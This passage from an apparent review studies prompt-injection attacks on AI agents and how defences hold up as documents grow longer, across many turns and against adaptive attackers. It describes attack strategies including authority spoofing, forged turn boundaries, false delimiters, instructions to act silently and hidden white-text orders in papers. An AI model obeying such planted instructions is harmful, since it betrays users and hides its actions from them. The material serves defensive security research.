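chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate per piece)^(number of pieces)

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 63% of clean documents that have 100 pieces. Liu and colleagues found in tests that smaller pieces led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms, and that no piece size gave a good balance.

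These tests had no short documents for comparison, so they can't show that length caused the errors. Authority spoofing reads like an ordinary notice, so some detectors might miss it even in a single paragraph.

### How much of the failure is due to length?

The main comparison tests defences that try to stop the model from obeying injected instructions. Attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, succeeded at most 1% of the time on three benchmarks with short inputs, but 78% of the time on LongPIBench. Liu and colleagues write that they used the combined attack throughout. But 78% is also the average of this model's four results under authority spoofing (100%, 100%, 40% and 71%), and the figure for every other defence in the comparison matches its authority-spoofing average too. The LongPIBench results therefore probably come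 from a different attack, as well as different tasks and longer inputs.

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to isolating length. It keeps the task, the attack and the model fixed, and gives the reviewer the abstract alone, the abstract with two sections, or the full paper. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of the short benchmarks and the main paper-review test. SecInfer uses extra computation when the model answers, while PromptLocate tries to find and delete the injected passage.

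| Defence | Short benchmarks | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper | Main test, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28–67 | 92 | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| Warning in the directions | 27–61 | 93 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Delimiters | 28–63 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 100 |
| Request repeated after the text | 28–62 | 90 | 93 | 96 | 100 |
| SecInfer | 0–1 | 92 | 93 | 91 | 100 |
| PromptLocate | 0 | 13 | 19 | 45 | 56 |
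| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 0–1 | 0 | 2 | 78 | 100 |

SecInfer stopped nearly all attacks on the short benchmarks but almost none on a single abstract. An abstract is also short, so the difference must come from the attack or the task rather than the length. The warning, the delimiters and the repeated request also failed on the abstract. Only PromptLocate and Meta-SecAlign resisted the attack in a short text and then became less effective as the text grew.

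All seven figures in the full-paper column equal the averages over the four tasks, although the experiment covered only paper review, so they may be a copying error. The conclusion about Meta-SecAlign holds either way, because 78% and the 100% from the main test are both far above 2%. The size of PromptLocate's loss is less certain, because the paper's text gives its average success rate on the long benchmark as 74% and the table gives 45%.

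The undefended baseline is also unreliable for emails and code. Liu and colleagues say they tested defences on Llama-3.1-8B, but the attack success rates they give for these tasks with no defence (97% and 94%) are those of Qwen3-8B. With Llama's own results as the baseline, Meta-SecAlign reduced attack success from 70% to 40% on emails and from 87% to 71% on code. That is still poor protection, though Liu and colleagues caution that the 70-billion-parameter version may do better.

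### The same questions in short and long texts

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) provides a cleaner test of length. It uses 694 questions, each with a short passage containing the answer and an unrelated injected instruction, such as a demand to write an advertisement. GPT-5.4-mini then expanded the text on both sides of the answer until the passages averaged about 4,000 words. The table shows the average success rate (%) of five attacks in the short and long passages.

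| Defence | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 → 75.5 | 76.5 → 73.5 |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the data | 43.1 → 81.4 | 70.5 → 71.4 |
| Warning about malicious content | 51.1 → 80.4 | 64.7 → 59.2 |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 56.6 → 58.0 | 61.2 → 52.2 |
| Request repeated after the text | 29.4 → 25.5 | 32.6 → 27.7 |

Without a defence, passage length made little difference. On Llama-3.1-70B, the reminder and the warning helped in short passages but not in long ones. On Qwen3-30B, they helped little even in short passages, so greater length could not weaken them much. Repeating the request still worked in long passages on both models.

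In the long passages, the defences were weaker against forged boundaries than the averages suggest. When the attack imitated the end of one turn and the start of another, its success rate against the repeated request on Llama-3.1-70B rose from 16.0% to 32.9% in the long passages, while the plain instruction's fell from 15.6% to 4.5%. Against the reminder, the forged boundary's success rate rose from 22.8% to 89.2%. The same defence can therefore get stronger or weaker with length depending on the type of attack, and a benchmark that uses only plain instructions would not show this.

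Phan and colleagues' own defence filters the text before the model reads it. It splits the passage into short spans and keeps those closest in meaning to the question and to each other. With this filter, the five attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B 0.6% of the time in short passages and 0.4% in long ones. A filter based on relevance can easily remove an instruction to write an advertisement, but a demand for a high score is highly relevant to a paper review. A reviewer also can't work from 40 selected spans.

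### Dilution or position?

Liu and colleagues offer two possible mechanisms but do not determine which is at work. The first is dilution, in which a defence's signal becomes too small a part of the input. Suppose a warning has 50 tokens, and each receives 20 times as much attention as an ordinary token in the document. With a 300-token document, the warning gets 1,000 ÷ 1,300, or 77%, of the attention. With a 12,000-token document, it gets 1,000 ÷ 13,000, or 8%. A model could compensate by attending more strongly to the warning, so dilution is not inevitable.

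The second mechanism is that extra text changes the position of other parts of the input. If the injected instruction is near the end, adding text between the developer's directions and the injected instruction moves the directions further from where the model writes its answer, while the injected instruction stays as close as before.

Phan and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-70B support position over dilution as the explanation. Dilution should weaken both a reminder before the text and a repeated request after it, since each is a tiny part of a long input, but on average only the reminder became less effective. But the two also differ in wording, and the doubled rate for forged turns shows that a defence at the end can weaken too.

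A better experiment would add the same harmless text in three places: before the directions, between the directions and the attack, and after the attack. If dilution is responsible, protection should fall by a similar amount wherever the text goes. If position is responsible, text before the directions should do little harm, because it doesn't change the distances between the directions, the attack and the answer. With an open model, researchers could also increase the distances without adding text, by skipping position numbers as Zehle and Aßenmacher did, so that any loss of protection would be due to position alone.

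### Do instructions fade during a conversation?

A model can also stop following a developer's rules as a conversation gets longer, even without an attacker. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on 500 system messages, each followed by five user turns. In conversations whose turns built on each other, GPT-4o had followed every relevant rule so far in 84.8% of conversations after one turn, 68.5% after two, 53.1% after three, 43.3% after four and 33.7% after five.

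The measure has to fall even if the model never gets worse, because one failure disqualifies the rest of the conversation. Dividing each figure by the previous one gives the success rate among conversations with no earlier failure, which is nearly flat at 81%, 78%, 82% and 78% for turns two to five. The surviving conversations are probably the easier ones, which could hide a small decline. Qin and colleagues also replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones. Later answers improved, mainly when the turns depended on each other, so some of the apparent forgetting is models copying their own mistakes.

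Longer tests from 2026 give different results for how much worse models get at following instructions. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy at each turn of 50-turn conversations with 11 models. When the user set a single rule at the start, such as a limit on the answer's length, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first and last turns. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, it fell by no more than 12%. When the user added three rules one after another, the average fall was 63%.

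In another version, the user replaced the rule every ten turns, and each time, even at turn 41, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level. The length of the conversation therefore can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, and the age of the instruction matters more. However, accuracy did fall faster after each replacement than it had at the start.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found that instructions barely weakened in seven newer models. The models satisfied both the current request and a standing rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a follow-up without Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the weakest model, compliance with the rule was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 tests at each depth, chance could explain that difference. In 88.6% of the failures in the main test, the model could still state the rule when asked. *Models Recall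 What They Violate* (2026) likewise reports that models restate constraints they are breaking, and that their adherence levels off after the second turn. Zhu and Yuan's samples are small, and their tables don't always agree. For example, one table gives GPT-5.4-mini 98.4% overall, while another gives it no more than 96% in any category.

The effect may also depend on whether a rule prohibits or requires something. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had 12 models debug a simulated server fault under eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it always included a required incident number. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation gets longer but keep following requirements. This would be a problem for security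 rules, since most of them are prohibitions.

The individual results support this less well than the title suggests. Mistral Large 3 also began to break a ban on code blocks, but it kept the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time. A simpler explanation for its failures is that bullet points and code blocks are strong habits in technical writing. Qwen 3.5 kept four of the five prohibitions at least 90% of the time but failed to end more than half of its answers with a required fixed tag. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. The rules were in a file that the user told the model to read, not in the system message.

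In a padding attack, the attacker plants no instruction and only makes the input longer, hoping that the model will stop following the developer's rules. Padding alone looks like an unreliable attack, at least on the two models that Gamage tested with neutral material. About 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions raised failure rates in several models, especially early in the session, but neutral material of similar length accounted for 38% of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. By turn 25, Llama failed in 47% of trials with or without the tool descriptions.

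Gamage recommends restating the rules every 7 to 10 turns for the two models that stopped following the bullet-point rule soonest. In Canaverde and colleagues' test, models recovered whenever the user set a new rule, which suggests that this could work, but Gamage didn't test it in any of the three conditions. None of these conversation studies included an injected instruction late in a session, so they don't show whether a warning about untrusted text would still protect an agent after 50 turns.

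## How do defences fare against attackers who adapt?

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks that researchers chose before testing began. These tests measure how a defence handles those attacks, which its developers have often already seen. A real attacker can read about the defence, try an attack and revise the text based on the result. An attack designed or refined against a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Sometimes a small change is enough. In Pulipaka and colleagues' memory tests, moving the attack into the interior of the document got it past a defence that had looked strong.

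### Trying again

An attacker can also repeat an attack that usually fails. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the calculation is the same as for a detector's false alarms over many pieces of a document. Over n attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 (1 − 0.99^100), and 99% in 500. An attacker can easily make thousands of attempts by sending an email to thousands of people whose assistants will read it.

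Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 tasks, and the attack always works on one of them and never on the other 99. A hundred attempts on a randomly chosen task then have a 1% chance of success, the same as a single attempt. But an attacker who learns from failures improves, so the success rate of early attempts understates the danger from later ones.

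The formula was far off in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the model while it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after eight. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, and about a fifth seem to have withstood all 200 attempts.

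### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. They included prompting methods such as spotlighting, trained models such as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, text filters, and two detectors that rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

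The researchers used four kinds of attacker: a program that followed the model's gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a search program that had a language model rewrite its most promising attempts, and more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. All four repeatedly proposed texts, scored the responses and revised the promising ones. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

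The search program could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for a fixed attack included in the benchmark and then for the search. The sandwich defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
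| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Sandwich | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of the same cases. A developer who tested the model with only the fixed attack would have seen a perfect score.

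Nasr and colleagues report that attack success rates against spotlighting and the sandwich defence rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to at least 95% with the search. The 1% is misleading because it comes from spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to ignore injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. Their conclusion that these prompting defences add no robustness is right for three of the four models. On GPT-5 Mini, however, spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, or by about 22 cases out of 80, which is more than sampling error would explain. But the search's results vary a lot from run to run, and it was run only once per case. Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would also break spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini.

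The successful attacks on the sandwich defence often presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. The defence repeats the user's request, which if anything gives the agent another reason to take that step.

Defensive training raised the median number of queries before a successful attack from 14 on Llama-3.3-70B to 37 on Meta-SecAlign 70B, the version trained to resist attacks. The increase could help against an attacker who gets only a few attempts, but a program can make 37 queries in minutes.

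The attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case tried, using text placed in front of the data. Its attacks on the trained defences mostly imitated system-level directions. StruQ's filter forced it to imitate authority in ordinary text. Position may also have helped, since StruQ's training always put the planted instruction at the end of the data and this attack came at the start. Running the same attack at both ends would show how much position contributed.

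PIGuard resisted attacks best of the defences in the table, but with it switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, down from 74%.

Human contestants did better than the search program. Both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people could try each combination. The best contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%.

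The contest also compared defended and undefended versions of the same task. Contestants succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash with spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), but less often against Grok 4 with spotlighting (2.7%) than without it (10.9%). They did not know which version had a defence, and they decided for themselves how often to try each, so neither difference is good evidence about spotlighting.

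Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text. In most of the chosen cases, the plan didn't depend on anything the attacker wrote, so the attack could not have succeeded. They add that a fair test would need cases where the plan partly depends on the untrusted text.

These attackers arguably had an unrealistic advantage, since somebody who leaves a comment on a web page can't watch a stranger's agent react to 800 versions of it. But anyone can pay for access to the same hosted model, build a similar agent and refine the comment on it before planting it. Whether this works depends on how well an attack transfers from the similar agent to the real target.

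### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly what action they had to cause. In most scenarios the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final reply. The organisers asked for the model companies' separate filters to be turned off.

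Contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower because a success also had to meet conditions other than the harmful action, such as concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those met the other conditions.

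The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 each. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, contestants should have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%. Uneven effort could explain part of the gap, since contestants chose their own targets.

Contestants also reused attacks that worked. One person contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all presenting the situation as a simulation with its own controls. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the overall rate mainly reflects the habits of a few dozen people.

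Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to test how well they transfer. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who rehearses would therefore do best to use the most resistant model available. However, only 44 of the attacks came from Opus 4.5, and many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had originally worked on. Of the whole set, 16% worked on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which they added for this test, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

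A language model sorted the attempts by strategy. The table shows some of the 27 categories.

| Strategy | Times used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the model's reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| False delimiters and markup | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Invented user and assistant messages | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Imitating a system message | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Arguing that the action is justified | 138,511 | 3.5% |
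| Telling the agent to act silently | 119,485 | 3.0% |
| Emotional appeals | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Forged structure did slightly better than argument, but the advantage was far smaller than in ChatInject, where role tags made a plain instruction about six times as successful on AgentDojo. The two results are hard to compare because ChatInject changed only the formatting, whereas contestants combined about four strategies per attempt and chose the ones they thought would work. They may have left out false delimiters when they expected a plain argument to succeed, and tried everything when a scenario was difficult. In the reruns, false delimiters and invented messages were among the three best strategies, at around 30%, but most of those attacks came from the weaker models.

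The contest can't settle whether placement matters, because the organisers fixed the slot for the attacker's text in every scenario.

### What the companies report

AI companies publish results from their own prompt-injection tests in system cards, the reports released with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported results by number of attempts, with and without its safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the agency Digital Applied (2026) highlighted a figure for adaptive attacks on coding in its summary of the 319-page system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes OpenAI's August update to its results for the three versions of GPT-5.6.

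| Model | Test | Attempts and safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, safeguards off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | By the 200th attempt, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | By the 200th attempt, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
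| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Average over OpenAI's test environments | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect injection | Average over OpenAI's test environments | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect injection | Average over OpenAI's test environments | 2.94% |

These models are no longer the newest. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The Fable 5.2 system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

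The table's figures don't support a ranking because they come from different tests. Of Fable 5's 0.41% and Sol's 3.77%, one figure covers coding and the other averages several kinds of agent task. The type of task can change the result greatly. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in coding but succeeded in a large majority of cases in a graphical interface. Each company also chose or built its own attacks.

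Whether a success rate is counted per attempt or per scenario matters just as much. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts on one scenario has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. A company could truthfully publish either number. The rate also depends on whether safeguards are on, in which case it describes the product, or off, which comes closer to describing the model. Even with safeguards on, more than half of the attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

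Figures from one company over time have the same problem. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, yet its coding figure is worse. Stronger attacks or harder scenarios seem a more likely cause than the model becoming easier to attack.

Outside results for GPT-5.6 also differ greatly between Guo and colleagues' agent tests and LongPIBench, so developers should look for the test most like their own application.

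OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks, succeeded in only about 0.05% of its direct attacks on Sol, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. Indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often. Sol may distinguish the developer from the user better than it distinguishes either from a web page, but the ratio would show this only if the two sets of attacks were equally strong.

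### Outside the laboratory

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers on the preprint server arXiv, by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions told AI tools to give only positive reviews or not to mention weaknesses. White text or tiny type hid them from human readers. One co-author defended this as a trap for lazy reviewers who let AI do their work.

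The trick depended on text formatted so that people can't see it but software reads it as usual. The instructions Nikkei quoted were short, plain orders without forged role tags. The report did not compare positions within a paper or show that any paper was accepted because of its hidden text. Such an order could plausibly have worked on models of the time, since a plain instruction worked on GPT-4o for about half of the papers in LongPIBench. Job applicants have hidden similar text in their CVs, also in tiny white type.

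Security researchers have demonstrated some of the best-known attacks on real products with agents that act on what they read. Dziemian and colleagues cite several by Johann Rehberger from 2024 and 2025. His targets included Microsoft's Copilot, which leaked personal information; ChatGPT's long-term memory; and Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Rehberger set out to show that each attack was possible, so these cases reveal little about whether another position or a forged role tag would have worked better. They show that products in public use were vulnerable, but not that criminals had harmed anyone the same way.
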